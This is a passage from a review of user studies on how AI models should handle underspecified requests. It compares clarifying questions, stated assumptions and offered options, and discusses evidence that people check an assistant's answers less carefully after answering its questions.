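| High-quality only | 3.65 | 72% | 2.96 | 90 s | 2.0 |

People did best on every measure except session time when they saw only high-quality questions. They found more correct pages in less time, and were more satisfied, than in sessions that always showed a question and included at least one good one. Their sessions still took longer than those with no questions. When a question was always shown, people were slower at finding correct pages than when none was shown.

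The differences in the table are less certain than they look. Average satisfaction differed by about a third of a point between people who saw high-quality questions and people who saw none, while individual ratings typically varied by about a point. For correct pages and session time, the paper marks no group as significantly different from the group without questions, and it reports no significance test for satisfaction. People who saw only low-quality questions were the least satisfied, yet they found correct pages almost as fast as people who saw only high-quality ones. They may have ignored the questions, since people across the study clicked an answer to about a quarter of the low-quality questions, compared with nearly two-thirds of the others.

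The order of the questions seemed to matter too. When one low-quality question followed another, average satisfaction was 2.97 and 48% of people rated the experience as helpful. When a high-quality question followed a low-quality one, the figures were 3.04 and 56%. Zou and colleagues take this to mean that a good question can partly make up for a bad one. If so, the effect was small. Sessions took about two minutes either way, and people saved roughly one more page after the good question, but the number of correct pages hardly changed (2.61 and 2.64).

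Asking a high-quality question before a low-quality one appeared to help more than the reverse order, with satisfaction at 3.28 compared with 3.04. The immediate effect on attention was larger. When a high-quality question came straight after a low-quality one, people spent 18 seconds on that results page and saved 0.32 correct pages, compared with 31 seconds and 0.65 pages when the previous question was also high-quality. People who have just seen a useless question may give less attention to what comes next. These comparisons are also uncertain, partly because a session with three or more questions could count towards several orders at once.

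An assistant could use people's reactions to decide whether to ask again. Zou and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether someone would click an answer to the next question. It was right 75.5% of the time, compared with about half the time for always or never predicting a click. Its accuracy fell to 51.7% without data on how long the person's mouse had rested on earlier questions. A chat assistant often has more obvious evidence, such as a user skipping two questions in a row.

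A bad question may be a bigger burden in conversation than in web search. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that people can skip a question on a results page and go straight to the links, which may not be possible with an assistant that only speaks. The same is true of a chat assistant that stops working until it gets a reply.

In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), an analysis of questions in search, longer questions and questions about a particular aspect of the topic tended to be more useful. This is a problem for estimates of user burden based on word count, such as REVOIR's, because a few extra words may make a question easier to answer.

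### Is answering easier than explaining?

Questions can also save effort if the alternative is to explain everything in advance. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in an experiment with 388 people. Some had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in writing. Others spent five minutes answering either yes-or-no or open-ended questions from GPT-4, or judging concrete examples it wrote. A few more judged existing news articles instead.

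The preferences concerned which online articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid e-mail address looks like. Everyone then made a series of choices, such as whether they would read a particular article, and GPT-4 predicted these choices from what each person had written. The researchers scored GPT-4 on the probability it gave to the person's actual choice and on how quickly that probability rose.

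On the measure that accounted for speed, GPT-4's questions did better than people's own descriptions in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the result for the loaf of bread wasn't statistically significant. People also generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example.

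People don't always know what they have left out. People who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage of it 5.3 out of 7, but only 3.9 after seeing the articles they had to choose between. For the loaf of bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an e-mail address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On e-mail addresses, GPT-4 did slightly worse with people's descriptions than with no information about them, though this may have been chance.

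So answering questions can be easier than writing a full specification, but most people who give an assistant a vague request never planned to write one. Their alternative to answering questions is to wait for a result and perhaps correct it. Li and colleagues didn't compare questions with that alternative. Zheng and colleagues came closer, but they measured the effort of evaluating the response. People rated the mental demand of that evaluation at 3.6 with questions and 3.8 without, which was not a significant difference.

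The form of a question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), chatbots followed up on people's survey answers. Asking people to confirm how the chatbot had understood them had little effect on their experience or on how many dropped out. Open-ended follow-ups sometimes drew out more detailed answers, but they demand more thought, so the paper recommends using them sparingly. An assistant might therefore do better to ask "Is €150 a night about right?" than "What are you looking for in a hotel?", if it has some basis for the figure.

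Clickable answers can make replying quicker still. In the product search, where people only had to choose "yes", "no" or "not sure", the median answer took about five seconds. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) describes a dataset in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, showed clarifying questions more than 74 million times, with an average of three clickable answers each. Neither study compared buttons with typed replies to the same questions, so it is unclear how much of the speed comes from the buttons and how much from the simplicity of the questions.

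Buttons can also lose information. Li and colleagues let people type any answer they liked, even to a yes-or-no question. When GPT-4 asked one participant whether to allow e-mail addresses with subdomains or special characters, the participant said yes to subdomains and underscores but no to plus signs. A "yes" button would have been faster but would have recorded the wrong rule for plus signs.

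## Do people check an answer less after being asked questions?

People seem to check an answer less after being asked questions, though most of the evidence comes from the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. People in that experiment who had answered questions reviewed recommendations more quickly and accepted more of them unchanged. It is less certain that the questions made people worse at spotting mistakes.

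### An answer that fits the preference but misses the deadline

Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as buying earbuds for cycling, planning a night in New York or renting an apartment in Chicago. For each decision, a brief stayed on the screen throughout. It listed three firm requirements and left one preference open alongside each.

One decision was to buy a smart lock. The brief required a keypad, installation within a week, and access for a neighbour on all eleven days of cat-sitting. It left out whether the participant would rather fit the lock or pay someone else to do it. When the assistant asked, it offered these two answers and explained that people who fitted the lock themselves would have to deal with the door if it stuck, while people who hired someone would pay for the visit. If a participant chose to fit the lock, the faulty recommendation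 was to do so at no cost, but it mentioned that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive, which was too late to install the lock within the required week.

Participants could catch every fault by comparing the recommendation with the brief. Zheng and colleagues chose this type of fault because only one of the 21 people in their pilot study spotted the other type they tried, a recommendation that contradicted its source.

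Half the participants answered questions about two of the three open preferences, and the assistant followed their answers. For the other half, the assistant chose all three at random without telling them. The experiment therefore compares clarifying questions with silent assumptions and doesn't test assumptions that the assistant states.

Each participant read three recommendations of about 200 words each, two of them faulty. The researchers assembled these from paragraphs prepared in advance, so both groups read very similar text. Participants then either selected the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant, or said they would use the recommendation as it was.

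### Quicker reading and more acceptance

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Time spent deciding and writing any request | 81 s | 60 s |
| Recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct ones accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty ones accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the recommendation unchanged (0–100) | 61 | 68 |

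All six differences are statistically significant, but most of the p-values are between 0.02 and 0.04, so a repeat of the experiment might not reproduce every one. The evidence is strongest for the difference in reading time (p = 0.003). That difference also appeared when the recommendation was correct, so finding more faults can't be the only reason people who weren't asked questions read for longer. The difference in time spent deciding is harder to interpret. People who had answered questions wrote a request in response to 40% of recommendations, compared with 54% in the other group, so they saved some of that time by typing less. They also opened the sources behind the recommendation slightly less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

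The questions led people to accept more recommendations, both correct and faulty, but did little to change how well they told the two apart. People accepted correct recommendations more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by 24 points with them.

Whether this extra acceptance is a problem depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two-thirds of the recommendations in this experiment were faulty, so most of the extra acceptances were mistakes. If one in ten were faulty instead, and people accepted correct and faulty ones at the same rates as in the experiment, the questions would lead people to accept 135 more correct recommendations and 13 more faulty ones out of every 1,000. That could be a good trade if the mistakes are purchases of the wrong earbuds, but not if they are leases with deposits people can't afford.

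### Which faults did people miss?

Someone may reject a faulty recommendation without noticing the fault, for example because they dislike the hotel but never see that lunch starts too late. People who hadn't answered questions had more reason to reject recommendations for personal reasons, because the assistant had picked their preferences at random. They asked for a change based on personal preference in 19% of cases, compared with 11% among people who had answered questions. Part of the 13-point rise in acceptance of faulty recommendations could therefore have occurred because the recommendations suited people better.

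Zheng and colleagues also used stricter measures. They recorded whether people kept the paragraph that contained the fault, and whether their written request named the fault. At the end of the study, they explained each fault and asked whether the participant had noticed it. The results also depend on whether the assistant had asked about the part of the decision that contained the fault. In the smart-lock example, it might have asked who would install the lock, or only about the lock and the neighbour's access.

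| Faulty recommendations only | No questions | Questions, fault in a part not asked about | Questions, fault in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

Among people who had answered questions, the difference between the two kinds of fault is significant in the first three rows but not for noticing. The faults themselves can't explain this pattern, because each of the 18 appeared equally often in a part the assistant had asked about and in a part it hadn't.

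The first two columns show that when the assistant hadn't asked about the part with the fault, people caught the fault about as often as people who had answered no questions. So the extra misses seem to have been mostly in the topics that the questions covered. People may have skimmed those paragraphs and read the remaining one as carefully as usual, but the reading times can't confirm this because the researchers timed the whole recommendation, not each paragraph.

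When the two right-hand columns are combined, the stricter measures give less support to a general effect. People who had answered questions kept 66% of the faulty paragraphs, compared with 57% in the other group, and named the fault in 30% of cases, compared with 38%. They also said they had noticed fewer of the faults (40% compared with 50%). None of these differences was statistically significant, but all three point towards less effective checking, and a larger experiment might confirm it. For now, there is better evidence that people overlook faults in the topics they have just discussed than that they check the whole answer less carefully.

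People who suspected a problem rarely acted on it. Participants kept 24% of the faulty paragraphs when they said they had noticed the fault, but 90% when they said they had only suspected a problem and 92% when they said they had noticed nothing. They reported this after the researchers had explained the faults, so some may have remembered a suspicion they never had. But in both groups, participants asked the assistant to check one of the requirements after only 3% of recommendations.

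### Did the questions make people trust the assistant more?

The two groups gave similar ratings on three items from a standard questionnaire about trust in automated systems, with no statistically significant differences. But 81% of the people who had answered questions agreed that doing so made them trust the final response more.

These results are compatible. The standard items measured trust in the assistant in general, while the 81% were judging how the questions affected the response. People can feel surer of a particular recommendation without trusting the assistant more in general, and their confidence in using the recommendation did rise. But only people who had answered questions could say whether the questions had increased their trust, so the 81% figure has no comparison group. The figure also relies on people knowing what changed their minds. The similar scores on general trust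 don't prove that it stayed the same, since 90 people per group may be too few to detect a small difference.

Other ratings did change. On seven-point scales, people who had answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of their requirements and preferences at 5.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group, and their satisfaction at 5.3, compared with 4.9. They also felt less need to double-check the recommendations (5.1 compared with 5.7) and felt they had fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of. So researchers can detect a change in checking by asking people about it directly, and trust scores are a poor substitute for doing so.

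Research on automation has often assumed that people check less when they trust more. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions whether this applies to chatbots, where people can easily compare an answer with another source, request a new one, or ask for the reasoning. Checking might then be a routine that has little to do with trust. In the results from Zheng and colleagues, people put less effort into checking after two questions about preferences, but didn't report significantly more trust. This partly fits that view, though the questions shouldn't have changed how much people checked if checking were a fixed routine.

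Zheng and colleagues also cite *Ask Before or After?* (Jung and colleagues, 2026), which found that clarifying questions can increase trust and confidence but demand more mental effort. The finding on trust differs from that of Zheng and colleagues, at least for the general trust items. The findings on effort may be compatible, because the similar scores for mental demand in Zheng and colleagues' experiment covered only the effort of evaluating the recommendation, not of answering the questions. Still, only 17% of Zheng and colleagues' participants agreed that answering had taken extra effort, perhaps because they just had to choose between two options.

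### Two explanations for the missed faults

One explanation is that answering a question makes the matter feel settled. In Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, people stop working on a point once they believe the other person has understood it well enough. A participant who tells the assistant that they will install the lock themselves, and then reads a recommendation to do so, has good evidence that it understood this. That doesn't guarantee that the bracket will arrive by the deadline, but the participant may treat the whole subject of installation as finished and not check.

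The other explanation is that the recommendation feels personal. The paragraph on installation recommends what the participant wanted, so they like it and read on. If so, the question matters only because it revealed the participant's preference, and an assistant that found the same preference in an old e-mail would produce the same effect.

Both explanations predict that people will miss more faults in the paragraphs the assistant asked about. This design can't separate them, because only those paragraphs were sure to match people's preferences. Zheng and colleagues suspect that personal fit accounts for much of the extra acceptance of particular paragraphs, and that a sense of having settled the matter accounts for the general drop in effort. They reason that personal fit alone might not make people feel that the whole recommendation needed less checking.

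The researchers could also ask everyone at the end of the experiment which options they would have preferred. Some of the randomly chosen paragraphs would match those preferences by chance. If people missed more faults in these paragraphs than in the others, personal fit would affect how many faults people miss even when no question is asked.

People who had answered questions may also have read faster partly because they had already thought about two of the three topics and needed less time to understand the recommendation. The 26-second drop in reading time therefore doesn't necessarily reflect an equal drop in checking. Zheng and colleagues note, however, that familiarity doesn't explain why people accepted more faults in those two topics.

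### How far the result applies to everyday use

Participants had little reason to care whether the lock arrived on time, because the choices were hypothetical and the requirements came from the researchers. They sent a prewritten request instead of describing their own needs. Someone who has promised a neighbour access from the 12th may remember that date better than someone who read it in a brief a minute earlier. But the researchers also told participants to compare each recommendation with the requirements and kept those requirements in view, which real chatbots don't usually do. People at home might check more carefully because the result matters to them, or less carefully because nobody has told them to check.

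The measured time saving also leaves out the time people spent answering the questions, because Zheng and colleagues started timing after the recommendation arrived. People who answered questions spent about 46 seconds less reading each recommendation and making a decision. If each question took 20 seconds to answer, most of that saving would disappear.

The questions were also unusually good. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote three candidates for each preference, and two researchers rated them to choose the best. Participants gave the chosen questions nearly 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Irrelevant questions might have the opposite effect, because people would have reason to doubt that the assistant had understood them. The type of fault may matter too. People who had chosen to install the lock themselves would probably have noticed a recommendation to hire someone.

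Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied real conversations rather than hypothetical choices. From two large collections of chatbot conversations, they took about 369,000 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, and used a language model to label each reply. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of cases. In the rest, they carried on as if the answer was fine.

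This gives some indication of how often people openly question an answer, but it doesn't test the effect of clarifying questions, because Biswas and Lin didn't include them among the eleven features of answers they recorded. The logs also miss private checks. A user who looks up a deadline on an official website, finds the chatbot was right and moves on counts as having accepted the answer. Adding clarifying questions to the analysis would help but wouldn't isolate their effect, because assistants probably ask more often when a request is vague, and people may check answers to vague requests differently anyway.

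An experiment on a related subject, Lee, Hua and Alayoubi's *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, suggests the opposite. In it, 194 people asked Google's chatbot Gemini four controversial health questions. Some had no instructions to customise the responses, some could choose to, and some had to. Customising gave people a greater sense of control, which was associated with higher satisfaction and a stronger intention to check the facts. So people who have some control over an answer don't necessarily become less critical of it.

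This doesn't directly contradict the smart-lock result. Lee and colleagues measured what people intended to do, while Zheng and colleagues measured time and acceptance. The health questions were also meant to make people suspect misinformation. Choosing to adjust a response may also make people feel in charge, unlike answering the assistant's questions. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, and doing so would be more informative than either comparison.

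### What a missed fault adds to the cost of asking

To allow for less checking after a question, the expected-cost rule should add to the cost of the question

share of answers with some other fault × extra share of those faults that people miss × cost of a missed fault

In the earlier example of a 20-second question and a two-minute repair, asking was worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess exceeded 18.5%. Suppose that one answer in ten has some other fault, and that asking raises the share of these faults people miss by 9 percentage points, the difference between the groups in how often they kept the faulty paragraph. If each missed fault wastes half an hour, asking uses about 16 more seconds on average, and the threshold rises to about 34%. If each wastes only two minutes, asking uses about one more second, and the threshold barely changes.

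The 9% figure is rough because it came from only two questions per recommendation, and the difference may be due to chance. The calculation also ignores the time people save by reading faster. Counting that time would reduce the net time questions appear to take, but people may save some of it by skipping checks that would have caught the fault.

### Can assistants ask without reducing checking?

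Zheng and colleagues propose three remedies but tested none of them. The first is for the interface to show what the questions did and didn't settle. For the smart lock, it might show that the recommendation follows the user's choice to install the lock themselves, and list separately whether the program had checked the one-week deadline. They warn that simply marking installation as "covered" could make people even less likely to look at it again.

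Research suggests that other kinds of added information differ in how they affect people's reliance on an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. A "deadline checked" label could work like an explanation and reassure people even when the check was wrong. Showing the delivery date next to the deadline would make it easier for users to compare the two and judge for themselves.

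The second remedy is cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people after the answer arrives so that they have to reason about it before they can accept it. For example, the assistant might ask the user to compare the installation date with their deadline. Zheng and colleagues stress that the interruption should prompt a real comparison and not just ask for another confirmation, since people can click through a confirmation as carelessly as they sometimes approve an agent's actions.

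Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in an experiment with 214 people, who used an AI system that produced a plan for a writing task and a draft based on it. Before they could review the draft, some participants answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they didn't increase mental load. Doing both exercises had no clear benefit and may have been worse.

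These results are encouraging, because a question about the assistant's assumptions is close to what Zheng and colleagues have in mind. But the participants hadn't first answered clarifying questions about what they wanted, so it's unknown whether the exercise would work on someone who already considers the matter settled. People thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, although it was less effective, so a developer who relied on users' opinions of helpfulness would have chosen the less effective exercise.

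*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three cognitive forcing methods didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The methods were especially unhelpful for people with little inclination to think hard. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research in which the methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. If an assistant asks two questions before an answer and another afterwards, the third could undo any increase in users' satisfaction from the first two.

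The third remedy is for the system to do more of the checking, especially of the parts of an answer that use what the user has just said. The system can already identify those parts, and people in the experiment missed the most faults there. Before recommending the smart lock, it could compare the bracket's two-week delivery time with the one-week deadline and look for another option. This would take no effort from the user, but it would work only if the check were better than the process that produced the answer. A model that missed the deadline while writing might miss it again while checking, so a separate check against a list of the user's requirements would probably be safer than asking the model whether its answer looks right.

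## Do people prefer a question, a stated assumption or a set of options?

People who compared mock conversations with a chatbot preferred options to a yes-or-no question, and people who used assistants whose guesses they could edit mostly liked them. But no published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to compare a plain question, a stated assumption and a set of options on the same underspecified request. In most existing studies, the assistants also differed in other ways.

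### Options after a misunderstanding

Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Resilient Chatbots*, compared eight ways for a chatbot to recover after misunderstanding someone. In one mock conversation, a bank customer wants to add their daughter to a credit card, but the chatbot takes this as a request to add a card. Participants saw two versions of a conversation side by side, each with a different recovery, and said which chatbot they preferred and why. In half the conversations, the customer's second attempt failed too. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,624 comparisons from 203 Mechanical Turk workers.

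Four of the eight recoveries roughly match the responses an assistant can give to an underspecified request.

- The chatbot acts on its best guess without comment, which is a silent assumption.
- It acts on its best guess but highlights the words that led to it, such as "add" and "card". This is the closest to a stated assumption.
- It asks whether its best guess is right, which is a clarifying question.
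- It lists several things the customer might want, plus "none of the above".

In the other four, the chatbot repeated its opening prompt, passed the customer to a human, pointed out words it didn't recognise, or explained which keywords it had used and asked for confirmation.

People preferred options to all seven alternatives. The evidence was weakest for the comparison with pointing out unrecognised words (p = 0.002), which is borderline after a correction for all 28 possible pairs; the researchers corrected for only eight. People showed no clear preference among the silent guess, the highlighted guess and the yes-or-no question. There is no sign that they preferred being asked "is that correct?" to getting a wrong response without comment (p = 0.83).

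People said options resolved the problem faster, reduced typing and made the chatbot seem more intelligent. They also liked "none of the above" because it let them reject the listed options. They complained that the options added clutter and extra reading and made the conversation unnatural. The yes-or-no question seemed polite and natural, but it made the conversation longer.

The question was at a disadvantage, though, because it always proposed a wrong guess, which the customer had to reject before explaining again. A good question about a missing detail gets the assistant closer to the answer. The customer's original request was also reasonably clear, so the study is more about misunderstood requests than incomplete ones.

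Participants only watched these conversations and didn't have to type, click or deal with the result. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out some of the effort. A real chatbot may list the wrong options several times, in which case the user might have done better to rephrase the request at the start.

It is also unclear how far the ranking applies to other requests. Ashktorab and colleagues found no significant differences between banking, shopping and travel. But in *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (2023), a study of customer-service chatbots, participants' comments suggested that the best way for a chatbot to recover might depend on the type of request. The size of the result may matter too. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) notes that today's generative systems produce results that are much larger than a chatbot's reply and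 harder to inspect. Choosing between three ten-page reports could take an hour, rather than the few seconds it takes to choose between three bank services.

### A guess that people can change

An assistant can also produce a result immediately and make its guesses easy to change. *DataTone* (Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2015) does this for charts. If someone with data on Olympic athletes types "show me medals for hockey and skating by country", the program draws the chart it ranks as most likely. Menus below the request let the user choose between ice hockey and field hockey, between three kinds of skating, and between all medals and just gold, silver or bronze. Other menus change the chart type. The program saves each correction, so a user only has to choose ice hockey once.

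Gao and colleagues compared DataTone with Watson Analytics, an IBM product that responded to a request with a list of similar questions it could answer. The user chose one and could then adjust the chart. The study therefore roughly compared a visible guess, in DataTone, with a set of options shown before any result, in Watson Analytics.

Sixteen people used each program for ten minutes. The researchers gave them facts, such as that North Dakota has the fewest people without jobs, and asked them to make a chart showing each one. On average, people charted 5.4 facts correctly with DataTone and 2.0 with Watson. Of the facts they attempted, they charted about 98% correctly with DataTone and 84% with Watson. Fourteen people preferred DataTone. One said they hadn't worried about wording because it was "easy to correct mistakes".

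Gao and colleagues built one of the two programs and admit that the comparison was difficult because the programs looked completely different and Watson was more polished. They compared whole programs, so the menus may account for only part of the gap. The task also made wrong guesses easy to spot. Someone who already knows that North Dakota should come last can see at once that a chart is wrong, unlike someone using the chart to find out which state comes last.

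A visible guess can be especially helpful when a word has no fixed set of meanings. *Eviza* (2016) describes a program that responds to "find large earthquakes near California" by showing earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more within 100 miles of the state's border. The program then adds controls for "large" and "near". Many people would struggle to say what magnitude they meant, but could look at the map and decide it showed too few earthquakes.

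### Editing a list of assumptions

A data analysis can involve many more assumptions than a map, and some of them don't show in the result. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues first watched 15 participants analyse data with ChatGPT. The participants wrote 301 prompts, and in 36 of them they corrected an assumption ChatGPT had made.

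The researchers then built two tools that listed the AI's assumptions as text the user could edit. Stepwise showed the assumptions and code for one step at a time. Phasewise started with assumptions about each relevant column of the data, then showed a plan, then all the code. The researchers compared these with a chat tool that also listed its assumptions but let users change them only by writing another prompt. Because all three tools stated their assumptions, the study tested whether it helps to make them directly editable and couldn't test whether stating them helps in the first place.

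Eighteen experienced analysts did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had chosen and altered the data so that the AI got every task wrong unless the analyst intervened. In one task, the analyst had to find the five highest-rated Nivea products, but the AI overlooked some of them because the data listed them under several sub-brands.

| | Chat with fixed assumptions | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
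| Times an analyst declared a task finished with an error left | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks not completed correctly | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 9 min | 10 min | 11 min |

Analysts felt more in control with both new tools and found it easier to correct the AI and verify its work. But in this small study, the tools made no significant difference to how long analysts took or how many errors they overlooked. Failures were too rare to compare, because whenever an analyst declared a task finished too early, the researcher pointed out a remaining error. The new tools also let people edit the code and ask side questions, which may explain some of the increased sense of control.

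The analysts' comments suggest that being able to edit an assumption can make people think about it. One said they would "just go with it" when the assumptions were fixed, but became more critical when they could change them. Others found editing a burden. People felt more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with the chat tool, and some analysts preferred to correct the AI in ordinary language. Some avoided changing an early assumption because doing so erased their later edits.

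Many people wanted to see a result before correcting anything. Kazemitabaar and colleagues therefore suggest that a tool should first try to complete the whole task, then give the user many chances to correct the result. DataTone works this way, and Google's health assistant did something similar by showing a provisional answer beside its questions.

### Options while an agent works

When an agent operates a website for someone, it often has to make choices that the user didn't foresee. This is a particular problem for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily glance at the alternatives on the page. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people an agent to use for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but in 182 of them it hadn't asked about a choice that the request left open. When one participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, for example,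 the agent picked one of several equally cheap drinks without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings.

In follow-up interviews, participants said in 95% of such cases that they hadn't realised there were several valid options. The paper describes interviews about only 12 ambiguous tasks, which can't produce exactly 95%, so the figure is best read as "nearly all". The agent kept a written list of its steps and reasoning, but this evidently did little to alert people to the choices it had made. An assumption stated somewhere in a long log may be no more noticeable than an unstated one.

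The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at these choices, describes the differences and gives the user buttons or fields to fill in. It also tells the user which default values it has set, so it combines options with stated assumptions. Ten other blind or low-vision people compared Morae with TaxyAI, which Morae and the field-study agent were based on, and with OpenAI's Operator, which sometimes pauses for the user.

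| Averages | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete tasks | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All ten people preferred Morae, although it took about 50% longer than Operator. They also made more varied choices with it, which suggests that the other agents steered different people towards the same products and settings.

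Morae and Operator also differed in ways other than the pauses, though. Morae played sounds to indicate what it was doing and confirmed when it had finished. Operator showed its browser as a stream of images, which made its work hard to check with a screen reader. Sighted people might benefit less from the pauses because they can see some of the alternatives, but Peng and colleagues didn't test this.

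Offering options also causes problems when the agent misjudges whether there is a choice to make. In a separate test on 256 tasks, about 60% of Morae's pauses came at the right point, and it caught about 70% of the points where it should have paused. It succeeded on 66% of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with Operator's 51%. On tasks that didn't need one, where any pause counted as a failure, it succeeded on 45%, compared with Operator's 56%.

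### One vague chart request in three forms

To compare the three responses fairly, researchers would have to give people the same request and the same model, and vary only how the assistant handled the missing detail. They would also have to count the mistakes people didn't notice. The invented example below shows what such a comparison might measure.

Suppose the manager of a chain of shops asks for a chart of its best shops last year. "Best" could refer to revenue or profit, and "last year" to the calendar or financial year. The manager wants profit for the calendar year.

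| | Clarifying question | Stated assumption | Offered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant shows first | "Should I rank the shops by revenue or profit?" | A revenue chart with the caption "Ranked by revenue, January to December" and a menu for each choice | A revenue chart and a profit chart |
| What the manager reads | One sentence | One chart and its caption | Two charts and their labels |
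| What the manager decides | Which measure to use, before seeing any figures | Whether the caption matches what they meant | Which chart answers their question |
| What the manager may have to repair | The year, if the assistant guesses it wrongly | The measure, with one click | The year, or the measure if neither chart is right |

The question works well if the manager already knows they want profit. If they haven't thought about it, the two charts are more informative, because they might show that the shop with the highest revenue is only fifth by profit. But covering both measures and both kinds of year would take four charts, while a caption can state in a few extra words which kind of year was used.

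The stated assumption usually requires the least work, as long as the manager reads the caption. Its average cost is

time to read the caption + chance of a wrong guess × (share noticed × time for a quick fix + share missed × cost of a missed mistake)

Suppose answering the question takes ten seconds and always settles the matter, reading the caption takes three seconds, and changing the menu takes five. If the guess is wrong 40% of the time and the manager always notices, the stated assumption takes five seconds on average, half as long as the question. If comparing two charts takes 15 seconds, options are the slowest of the three and are worth the extra time only if seeing both charts leads to a better choice.

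The result changes if the manager sometimes misses the caption. Suppose a missed mistake means presenting the wrong ranking at a meeting and spending half an hour putting it right. If the manager misses just 5% of the wrong guesses, the average time lost with the stated assumption rises from five seconds to about 41. The question becomes the better choice once the manager misses more than about one wrong guess in 140. If a missed mistake wastes only two minutes, that threshold rises to about 11% of wrong guesses.

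### When people notice a wrong guess

A visible guess should therefore work better than a question when the user can check it at a glance and undo it easily, and when a missed mistake would do little harm. DataTone's charts met these conditions. People knew from the fact what to look for, and they could change the chart with one click in the menus next to it. A revenue chart is harder to check, because it looks just as plausible as a profit chart to someone who doesn't know the figures. The manager could spot the mistake only by reading the caption.

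Even experts who are looking for mistakes can miss them. Kazemitabaar and colleagues told their analysts that finding the AI's errors was their responsibility, and all three tools listed assumptions. In 31 of 108 attempts, the analysts still declared the task finished when errors remained. Some of the assumptions didn't say how the AI would calculate something, so reading the list wasn't always enough to catch a problem.

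Where the assistant states an assumption probably matters too. The caption "ranked by revenue" directly above a chart is easier to connect with the result than the same words in a list of 12 assumptions. It might also help to mention how the result would change under another assumption, for example that a different shop would come first if ranked by profit. None of these studies compared positions or wordings, so we can't tell from them how many more people would notice the assumption.

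Options make a choice harder to overlook because the user has to make it, but the user could still miss a mistake elsewhere in the result. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people overlooked more faults in topics they had just been asked about. Similarly, a manager who has just picked the profit chart may be less likely to notice that it covers the wrong year.

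## When during a long task do people want to be consulted?

Most people seem to want a few chances to check a long task while it is under way. The main evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that 39 of 48 people preferred check-ins during a task to a single check at the end. Those check-ins helped people catch an agent's mistakes. Questions about what the user wants probably belong before the work starts, but few studies have tested their timing with people.

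### How people look for an agent's mistake

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three commercial agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use). The five tasks included booking a hotel, filling a shopping cart with pizza ingredients and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step on one task and only the finished result on the other four.

Seven of the eight participants were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. One got a result so far from what they meant that they considered the whole run wasted, and said they could have explained themselves if the agent had stopped earlier. Checking every step wasn't popular either. Another participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself." ChatGPT Agent lets users take control whenever they like, but six of the eight said they were still unsure when to look.

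When something had gone wrong, people usually dealt with it in the same order.

1. They confirmed whether the final screen matched what they had asked for.
2. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning. In one run, the log said that the agent had clicked on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it what to change.
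4. They waited while it redid the work from the faulty step onwards.

All 40 runs reached the first stage, 35 the second and 33 the third. In five runs, participants missed an error. In two others, they found it quicker to download the spreadsheet and fix it themselves.

### A model of when to check

Zhou and colleagues then calculated which check-ins would take the least time overall. Their model needs the agent's accuracy at each step and four durations:

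- *check*, the time a user takes to confirm that the work so far is right
- *inspect*, the time to examine one earlier step while looking for an error
- *explain*, the time to tell the agent what went wrong
- *redo*, the time the agent takes to repeat one step.

Under the model's assumptions, a result is clearly right or wrong, and one error spoils every later step. Once the user approves the work up to some point, all of it counts as correct, so a user who later finds a problem inspects the steps after that point in order. A user who checks a faulty result is also assumed to notice the fault every time, but people in the first study sometimes missed faults.

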